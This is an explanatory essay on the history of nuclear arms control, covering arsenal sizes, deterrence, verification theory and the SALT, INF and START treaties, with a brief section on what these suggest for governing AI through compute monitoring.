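# What nuclear arms control achieved, and what it suggests for governing AI

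## Nuclear weapons and the agreements to limit them since 1945

Nuclear weapons are bombs and missile warheads whose explosive force comes from reactions in the nuclei of atoms. The United States tested the first one in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped two more on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The two bombs dropped on Japan killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Nine states have them today. Russia and the United States have by far the most, and the other seven are China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

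Nuclear arms control is what governments do to limit the number of nuclear weapons, stop them spreading and make their use less likely. It includes treaties that cap arsenals, bans on testing, inspections of nuclear plants, export controls, direct communication lines between capitals, and pledges a government makes on its own. Many of the best-known agreements date from the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to about 1991. Most of those agreements bound only these two countries.

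### What a nuclear weapon needs

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material, design the weapon, and find a way to deliver it to a target. Obtaining the material is usually the hardest step. Fissile material can sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split further nuclei. Only a few substances can do this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the most common.

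Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, so a state has to enrich uranium to use it in a bomb, normally by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state has to separate it from the spent fuel. This is chemically simpler than enrichment, because it separates different elements rather than nearly identical forms of the same one. But spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*). Enrichment and separation plants also have civilian uses, since power reactors can run on enriched uranium and on recovered plutonium. A country with a large nuclear power industry may therefore already be part of the way to a bomb, which specialists call latent capability.

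The amount of fissile material also limits how many weapons a state can build. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that North Korea may have produced enough material for at least 90 warheads and has probably assembled about 60.

The design must bring the material together fast enough for the chain reaction to run its course before the device blows itself apart. In the 1950s both superpowers developed thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light nuclei, releasing far more energy. Engineers measure this energy in kilotons, each equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, and warheads in the present US arsenal range from 0.3 to 455 kilotons.

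A nuclear weapon's warhead contains the nuclear explosive, and the missile or bomber that carries it is the delivery vehicle. Analysts usually count arsenals in warheads. The United States has 400 nuclear missiles in silos, 14 submarines with room for 280 more, and 65 nuclear-capable bombers. One submarine missile can carry up to eight warheads, so a limit on missiles is different from a limit on warheads. Strategic weapons have long ranges and are aimed at an opponent's homeland, while tactical weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield.

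### Deterrence

Governments keep these weapons mainly for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so severe that attacking would not be worthwhile. The threat works only if the opponent believes that enough weapons would survive a first strike and that someone would order their use. Putting weapons on submarines, which are hard to find, and keeping missiles ready to launch both strengthen the first belief. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, put the time from order to launch at 5 to 15 minutes for US and Russian missiles on high alert. This readiness also leaves a president very little time to find out whether a warning of attack is real.

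It is hard to tell from events whether deterrence works. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director, Karim Haggag, cites the conflict as a challenge to the logic of deterrence. A defender of deterrence could answer that nuclear weapons failed to prevent the fighting but may have kept it short. Most arms control has not addressed this dispute. US and Soviet negotiators generally took deterrence for granted and aimed at strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or feels pressed to build more weapons.

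### Deployed, stored and retired warheads

Published warhead totals differ by thousands depending on which warheads the analyst includes. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads would need some preparation before use, such as fitting missing components. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the military stockpile, which is everything the armed forces could use. Retired warheads have left the stockpile and are waiting to be dismantled.

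Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads. Even dismantling a weapon can leave its plutonium core intact, and the United States still stores nearly 20,000 cores, most of them from weapons it has taken apart.

The estimates of Kristensen and Korda for January 2026 are as follows.

| Country | First test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Retired | Total |
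|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | – | 60 | – | 60 |
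| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

(A dash means none, negligible or unknown.)

Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of the world's stockpiled warheads and almost 86 percent of all warheads. Most of these figures are estimates with considerable margins of error. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 stockpiled warheads, while Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number is closer to 4,400. That difference is about the size of India's arsenal. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

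### The arsenal from 1945 to 2026

The longest yearly series of warhead counts is by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP. It begins with 6 warheads in 1945, all American. The world had 236 by 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, about 3,300 by 1955, and about 22,000 by 1960, when more than nine in ten were still American.

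The US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the official count of US warheads. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and had fallen to 25,830 by 1971, a year before the first US-Soviet agreement to limit strategic arms. The Soviet Union had only about 8,300 warheads in 1967 but kept building, and it overtook the United States around 1978.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked in 1986 at about 70,300, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Norris and Kristensen's older table lists 70,481 for that year, including 45,000 Soviet and 24,401 American warheads, which together made up more than 98 percent of the total. The Soviet figure appears to be an informed guess, because it jumps from 39,197 to a round 45,000 in a single year and then declines by even thousands, so the peak is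 less exact than these totals imply. Other compilers leave out retired warheads and arrive at a lower peak. *Global Nuclear Warhead Totals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives nearly 65,000 for 1986. Human Progress, a data site, breaks a similar total down into 40,159 Soviet and 23,317 American warheads, and its American figure matches the official US count.

The world stockpile shrank after 1986, sharply at times. The US stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992, stayed close to 10,500 around the turn of the century, dropped again in the 2000s, and stood at 3,748 in September 2023. In January 2026 the world total was 83 percent below its 1986 peak.

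Kristensen and colleagues say the overwhelming majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, and they object to officials who credit it to recent treaties. The older yearly table shows a more gradual decline, with about 56 percent of the drop between 1986 and 2009 occurring from 1990 to 2000, probably because it includes many retired Russian weapons awaiting dismantlement. By either account, reductions have since slowed a great deal. The U.S. Department of Energy dismantled 1,393 warheads in 1995 and 69 in 2023. The total number of warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones, while the number of usable warheads has risen slowly from a low of about 9,300 in 2017.

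### The main agreements

The agreements that matter most for the rest of the story belong to several different kinds.

- 1963, the hotline: a direct communication link between Washington and Moscow.
- 1963, the Partial Test Ban Treaty: a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to more states.
- 1972 and 1979, the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT): caps on US and Soviet strategic forces.
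- 1987, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: the elimination of a whole class of US and Soviet missiles.
- 1991, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START): cuts in US and Soviet strategic forces, with inspections.
- 1996, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT): a ban on all nuclear test explosions, which has never entered into force.
- 2010, New START: a lower cap on deployed US and Russian strategic forces, which expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

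Tactical weapons are largely missing from this list. The INF Treaty covered some shorter-range missiles, but no treaty has capped the number of tactical warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Even so, the United States has cut its tactical arsenal by more than 90 percent since 1991.

### Warheads and risk

The risk of a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its severity. To take invented numbers, if the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year and the war would kill 100 million people, the expected toll is a million deaths a year. Halving either the chance or the deaths would cut that to half a million. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war over 40 years is about 33 percent.

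Wars vary in severity, so a full estimate of expected harm would multiply the probability of each kind of war by its severity and add the results. A measure could reduce the risk from one kind and increase the risk from another. An agreement that made a deliberate attack less likely might do nothing to prevent a war started by a false alarm.

A drop in the number of warheads does not necessarily reduce either factor, but the potential severity appears to have fallen. According to estimates published by Our World in Data, the explosive power that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia could deliver in a first strike peaked at more than 15,000 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) in the early 1980s, enough to directly destroy over 40 percent of the world's urban land. The latest estimate is a little over 2,500 megatons, enough to destroy almost 7 percent.

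These estimates cover only direct destruction. According to Our World in Data's accompanying essay, *Nuclear weapons*, fallout and "nuclear winter", a cooling of the climate by smoke from burning cities, would cause more devastation than the explosions themselves, mainly through famine. Such harm does not necessarily shrink in proportion to the arsenal. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris judged that even the small arsenals of China, India, Pakistan and Israel could have catastrophic humanitarian and climatic effects well beyond their own regions.

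Warhead counts are a worse guide to how likely nuclear war is. Many historians think the world came closest to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it had fewer than half as many warheads as in 1986. Our World in Data counts more than a dozen close calls since 1945, some accidental and some deliberate.

The number of weapons on high alert probably matters more to the risk of accidental war than the total does, and it has not fallen with the total. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris estimated a world inventory of more than 17,000 warheads, with roughly 1,800 US and Russian ones on high alert. By January 2026 the inventory had fallen to 12,187, but Kristensen and Korda estimated that between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them US or Russian. Such estimates change with new information, so the increase may not be real, but there is no sign of a decrease.

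Assessing nuclear arms control means estimating which measures lowered the probability of nuclear war or the harm it would do, by how much, and what was given up for them. This is hard because it requires judging what would have happened without each measure, and there is only one history to judge from. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 could be explained by good agreements, effective deterrence or luck.

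People who work on the risks of advanced AI study nuclear arms control because it is the longest available record of rival governments trying to restrain a technology that each considered vital to its security. Some of the problems look similar for AI. Neither side wants to hold back unless it can check that the other is doing the same, and civilian and military uses draw on the same inputs.

Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, is also partly comparable to fissile material. A training run, the large computation that produces a model from data, needs great numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle count much as they count uranium. But a finished model is a file that people can copy, unlike a warhead. Private companies build the leading models, while governments ran the bomb programmes. Experts also still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe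 is and what form it would take, whereas after August 1945 every negotiator knew that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city.

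## Why rivals rarely limit arms, and how they check each other

When two hostile governments both build weapons, they often end up with much the same balance of power and less money. In principle, they could agree to keep their arsenals as they were. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 percent of world output, and ask why governments so seldom make such agreements. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a government can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect, and the usual explanation doesn't say why governments so often refuse to allow this.

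### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely limit arms because inspectors learn too much. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns what else is there and how to attack it. In their model, one state could arm. A second state could respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of them costly, or it could reward the first state for not arming and stop the reward if it detects cheating.

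In each period the first state decides whether to arm in secret. Leaving aside the model's discount on future payoffs, a deal can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and k is the cost of that work. G is what the state gains from success, compared with its position after being caught. τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it sets the upper limit on the reward. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest possible reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The state loses the reward if the other side detects the work, or if the work succeeds and the new weapon becomes known.

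As an invented example, let G be 100, k be 2 and S be 20. If λ is 10 percent, the temptation is 8, and the deal can hold as long as τ is at least a third. If the state's civilian industry lets it work faster and λ is 20 percent, the temptation is 18 and the deal needs a τ of nearly 88 percent.

So a deal requires a minimum level of monitoring. Sometimes a state can reach it with its own spies and satellites, an arrangement Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. In an open deal, the inspected state helps by supplying data or admitting inspectors. But this help also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and refuses to be that open. An open deal is possible only when the monitoring one side needs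 is less than the most the other can safely allow.

If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would do no better than if it had armed openly without a deal. The model also implies that a total ban needs closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none.

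### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. UN inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose job included concealing the programmes. The office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

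Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. Their claim about inspection is better supported than their claim about the war. Iraq opened palaces to UN inspectors in the winter before the invasion, but the United States still invaded.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty considered inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". Talks on armies and air forces failed. Factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, and conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men, so limits on these forces would have required inspectors. The Allies had used inspectors successfully in defeated Germany, but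 Britain refused to accept them at home, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers wanted to hide this weakness from friends as much as from enemies, because they feared France would see how little Britain's guarantee against a German attack was worth.

CIA analysts wrote in 1951 that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the superpowers could not agree on inspections. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections, and Moscow rejected it. American officials had privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either, as Coe and Vaynman document in an appendix. The two sides reached agreement in SALT I in 1972, after satellites had made inspectors unnecessary.

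Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but its officials later realised that Soviet inspectors could then ask to see almost any American site, even a breakfast cereal factory. In 1987 the two sides settled for narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a scanner at the gate let inspectors distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design.

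The INF case supports the theory well, since negotiators on both sides discussed the trade-off in almost these terms. The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is weaker evidence, because a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, so it had reason to refuse however good satellites were.

### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer another explanation for SALT I, which is that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known pads. They argue that this change mattered independently of better satellites. Both changes happened within a few years, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

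Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's appearance, how its makers develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it. When distinguishability is low, an arms control deal needs more monitoring. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors will see more that has nothing to do with the deal.

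Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a deal. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Deals rely on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including production of fissile material. Deals are possible with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no deals. |

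They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and expect military AI to fall into it. Anti-satellite weapons have been there since the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans found no way to prove it was harmless. Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s.

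Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, but they are isolated from most other military and economic activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

The pattern is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, and only two cases fall in the most favourable category. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

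### The verification toolkit

Verification usually starts with what a state can observe from outside. Treaties call satellites and similar intelligence sources "national technical means". Satellite photographs show silos, airfields and submarines in port, but not how many missiles are in storage or how many warheads each missile carries. SALT I therefore limited launchers instead of missiles.

Governments also exchange data, each declaring what weapons it has and where they are. Even a false declaration makes cheating harder, because once a government has listed its missile bases, a single missile found anywhere else is evidence of a violation.

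Counting rules deal with things the other side cannot see. The parties may agree, for example, to count every missile of a certain type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, so that nobody has to open one. This makes the count less accurate. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more.

Tags are unique identifiers, such as serial numbers or seals that are hard to copy, attached to permitted items. They let inspectors check a sample instead of counting everything. Suppose a state is allowed 1,000 missiles and mixes in 100 illegal ones. Inspectors who check 20 at random have about an 85 percent chance of finding at least one without a valid tag. Sampling does not work if the state keeps the extra missiles somewhere inspectors never go.

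On-site inspection can fill many of these gaps. Inspectors can compare a base with its declaration, watch a government destroy weapons, or stay at a factory gate to check what leaves. But inspection also exposes the inspected side more than any other tool does. One remedy is to send a neutral body that reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides must trust it to report cheating and to keep out spies. Iraq had good reason to doubt that UN inspectors would keep out spies.

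### The Baruch Plan

Governments first tried to bring the bomb under international control in 1946, before there were satellites. That March, advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, published the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They doubted that inspectors could police nationally owned nuclear plants, because the same plant could serve power stations or bombs. They proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material. Any nationally owned plant of this kind would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. This rule would have made a technology that is indistinguishable, in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, much easier to judge.

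President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan left the Soviet Union exposed, because it would open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The United States would be exposed under Gromyko's plan, since it would disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret.

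The Soviet government objected to inspection as interference in its internal affairs. It also had a military reason to refuse, because American planners knew little about where Soviet industry was, and a search for uranium mines and hidden plants would have given them a much better list of targets. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority on the new authority. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspection of nuclear plants but still rejected international ownership.

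The UN commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A different order of steps probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and showed no sign that he would stop it. The plan also aimed for zero weapons, which requires the closest monitoring, and the Soviet government depended heavily on secrecy.

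### Political openings

Rivals do sometimes agree to limit arms. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated.

She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval makes a government less sure about its rival. A government that is confident its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. If a new leader or public unrest makes it less confident, it may risk one, but only with intensive monitoring. Governments that already trust each other often rely on informal understandings. When they become less sure of each other, they write down their commitments and add light reporting requirements.

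Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had noted Reagan's declining popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped bring about the treaty. But political upheaval often happens without an arms agreement, so it can only be part of the explanation. Gorbachev's wish for a deal may have mattered more.

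### The sceptics' case

Another school considers monitoring irrelevant. In *House of cards*, the strategist Colin Gray (1992) argued that the more strongly states are inclined to fight, the less they will accept significant limits on their weapons, so arms control is either impossible or unimportant. On this view, treaties reflect relations between governments but do not influence them.

In August 2026, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, published a new version of the argument, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026). Dodge writes that hostile governments arm for political ends and will not give up weapons that serve them. She says these governments use negotiations to restrain American programmes and break terms that become inconvenient, while democratic leaders are slow to respond because they do not want to tell voters that a treaty has failed.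 She concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties of the kind it has usually made. Trachtenberg (2025) similarly argues that Russia and China want to displace the United States and so will not accept meaningful limits.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, punishment follows automatically once a state detects cheating. Dodge's point about compliance shows why this is a weakness. She notes that Germany and Japan exceeded their naval limits between the wars with very few consequences, and better monitoring is of little use if nobody acts on the results.

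Gray's paradox fits the failure of the Baruch Plan and the collapse of the naval treaties in the 1930s. It is much worse at explaining cases where the same governments limited one weapon but not another at the same time. The interwar powers limited battleships but not bombers. In June 1979 the superpowers signed SALT II while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. In the late 1980s, with relations improving, they agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles but again failed to limit anti-satellite weapons. Differences in how easily each side could check the other explain these outcomes better than hostility does.

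Rivals can also sign the same treaty for competing reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) describes how this produced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. US Defense Secretary Melvin Laird believed that American technology was ahead and wanted a large system. But the Senate approved the first phase in 1969 only on a tie-breaking vote, and Laird came to support strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to a system no larger than the one Congress would fund. State Department officials wanted strict limits because they thought missile defences were dangerous. Maurer shows that the treaty allowed research short of testing, as Laird's side wanted, although Dodge writes that it prohibited American missile defence research.

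The United States arguably gave up only what Congress was unlikely to fund, which would make the treaty unimportant in Gray's sense. That argument is harder to make about the Soviet Union, where no legislature would have blocked a larger system.

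## What SALT, INF and START limited

Between 1972 and 2010 Washington and Moscow signed eight main agreements limiting their nuclear missiles, bombers or missile defences. The limits are hard to compare because negotiators changed what they counted, from silos in 1972 to individual warheads in 2010.

| Agreement | What it counted | Ceiling for each side | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | 1,710 US, 2,359 Soviet | Satellites and other national means |
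| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defence sites and interceptors | 2 sites and 200 interceptors, later 1 and 100 | Satellites and other national means |
| SALT II, 1979 (never in force) | Missile launchers and bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | National means, counting rules |
| INF, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 0 | Inspections, factory monitors |
| START I, 1991 | Delivery vehicles, and warheads by rule | 1,600 and 6,000 | Inspections, factory monitors, data |
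| START II, 1993 (never in force) | Warheads | 3,000 to 3,500 | As START I, with additions |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | "Operationally deployed" warheads | 1,700 to 2,200 | Nothing of its own |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed delivery vehicles and warheads | 700 and 1,550 | Inspections, data, notifications |

Some critics say the agreements restrained only weapons that both governments had already decided they did not need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress. A ceiling restrains only a government that would otherwise have exceeded it, so the best evidence is what each side planned before signing. American plans are fairly well documented, but Soviet plans are much harder to establish because the Soviet Union published almost nothing about its forces.

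### SALT I and the multiple-warhead problem

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I on offensive weapons, froze launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles. Neither side could start new silos after 1 July 1972, though both could finish those they had begun. This held the United States to 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Soviet Union could increase its submarine tubes from 740 to 950, and the United States from 656 to 710, but only by dismantling an older launcher for each new tube. NATO (1973) put the combined ceilings at 1,710 American and 2,359 Soviet launchers.

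Negotiators also tried to limit the size of missiles, since a bigger missile can carry more. Neither side could turn a silo for light missiles into one for heavy missiles, or enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. But the two delegations never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile, and the United States announced its own definition. The agreement did not limit bombers, mobile missiles, or the number of warheads on each missile.

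The United States had already begun to deploy missiles carrying multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that can each strike a different target. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* says the negotiators did not limit MIRVs partly because the opening of the talks was delayed from 1968 to 1969. During that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

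Under the freeze, each side could replace a one-warhead missile in a silo with a missile carrying three or more. The Poseidon, a new American submarine missile, could carry up to ten warheads, so a submarine with 16 tubes could carry up to 160. The best yearly count is in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1990), published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers in every year from 1972 to 1979, while the warheads on them rose from 4,028 to 7,232. Soviet launchers rose by about a sixth, and Soviet missile warheads tripled from 2,005 to 6,003.

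These figures are probably somewhat high, because Norris and Cochran assume that Soviet missiles carried as many warheads as they could. The Pentagon's published totals, which are lower even though they include bombers, rose similarly, from 5,700 to 9,200 American warheads and from 2,500 to 5,000 Soviet ones.

The freeze probably did not stop much. The United States had not added a missile launcher since 1967, and in Norris and Cochran's count the Soviet build-up was already slowing, from 308 new land-based missiles in 1970 to 150 in 1971 and only 36 in 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* gives a Soviet rate of some 200 a year before the freeze, which on its own would suggest that the freeze halted a build-up. The exchange rule probably had a more definite effect. By 1978 the Soviet Union had retired its 209 oldest land-based missiles and doubled its submarine launchers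 to about 1,000.

### Missile defences

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two missile defence sites, and a later protocol reduced this to one. Because both sides could keep testing, the negotiators had to define missile defence. They limited search radars and restricted how either side could test anti-aircraft missiles, which might otherwise have served as disguised missile defences. Some American officials had wanted a total ban, partly because a ban on testing would have made secret work easier to detect.

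The ABM Treaty blocked a missile defence system that part of the US government wanted, although Congress was reluctant to pay for missile defences and might have blocked it anyway. The Pentagon had wanted a dozen sites, but *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that by 1971 it expected Congress to pay for only four. The Pentagon then proposed thousands of short-range interceptors next to missile silos. President Nixon turned the idea down because the Soviet Union would never have agreed to unequal limits. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

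### SALT II

SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250 in 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Satellites could not count warheads, so the negotiators agreed that if either side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type.

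The US Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments kept to much of it for several years. In September 1985 the United States took the submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service to stay under the treaty's ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles. President Reagan abandoned the limits the following year. The Soviet Union never made the cut to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers that ratification would have required, and in Norris and Cochran's count its total stayed near 2,540 until 1985. From 1979 to 1985 its strategic warheads rose from about 6,600 to 10,000, and American ones from 10,800 to almost 12,000.

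Without the limit on warheads per missile, the Soviet total might have risen further. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, each carrying ten warheads. By Norris and Cochran's figures, the SS-18 could lift more than three times as much as the later SS-24, which also carried ten. The Soviet Union could therefore probably have put more warheads on each SS-18, though it may not have wanted to.

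### INF

The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet weapons. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and prohibited producing or testing new ones. By the deadline of June 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692.

Inspectors first visited the declared bases to confirm the numbers, then watched the missiles being burned, blown up or crushed. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Resident inspectors also watched the gates of one missile factory in each country. Inspections ended in 2001.

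Neither government had been planning to scrap these missiles. The Soviet Union had begun deploying its main one, the SS-20, only in the late 1970s. NATO had decided in 1979 to put 572 new American missiles in Europe and was still installing them when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. Judging by force plans, the INF Treaty changed more than any other agreement in the table.

The INF Treaty had a smaller effect on the total arsenal. Each side could remove the nuclear explosive from a missile before destroying it, and the treaty did not cover strategic weapons. By Norris and Cochran's count, the combined number of American and Soviet strategic warheads rose slightly, from 23,615 in 1987 to 23,797 in 1989.

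### START I and its counting rules

START I was the first agreement to require cuts in deployed strategic warheads. It allowed each side 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Every deployed missile counted as carrying the number of warheads declared for its type, so a missile declared with ten used up ten of the 4,900. Inspectors could examine a quota of missiles each year to check that none carried more than the declared number. For missiles, these rules closed most of the gap SALT I had left.

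For bombers, the number of warheads counted stayed well below the number carried. Norris and Cochran (1990), in *Making A Virtue of Necessity*, analyzed the terms negotiators had reached by that April. A bomber carrying 24 bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, and an American bomber with 20 long-range cruise missiles counted as ten. They estimated that under a ceiling of 6,000 counted warheads, the United States would have about 9,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,000. Together the two arsenals would fall by about 30 percent, rather than the 50 percent officials were advertising.

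A small change in a counting rule could change the official count by about a thousand warheads. The US Navy wanted each of its new Trident II missiles to count as six warheads instead of eight. For a fleet of 21 submarines with 24 missiles each, that would have reduced the official count from 4,032 to 3,024 without removing any missiles.

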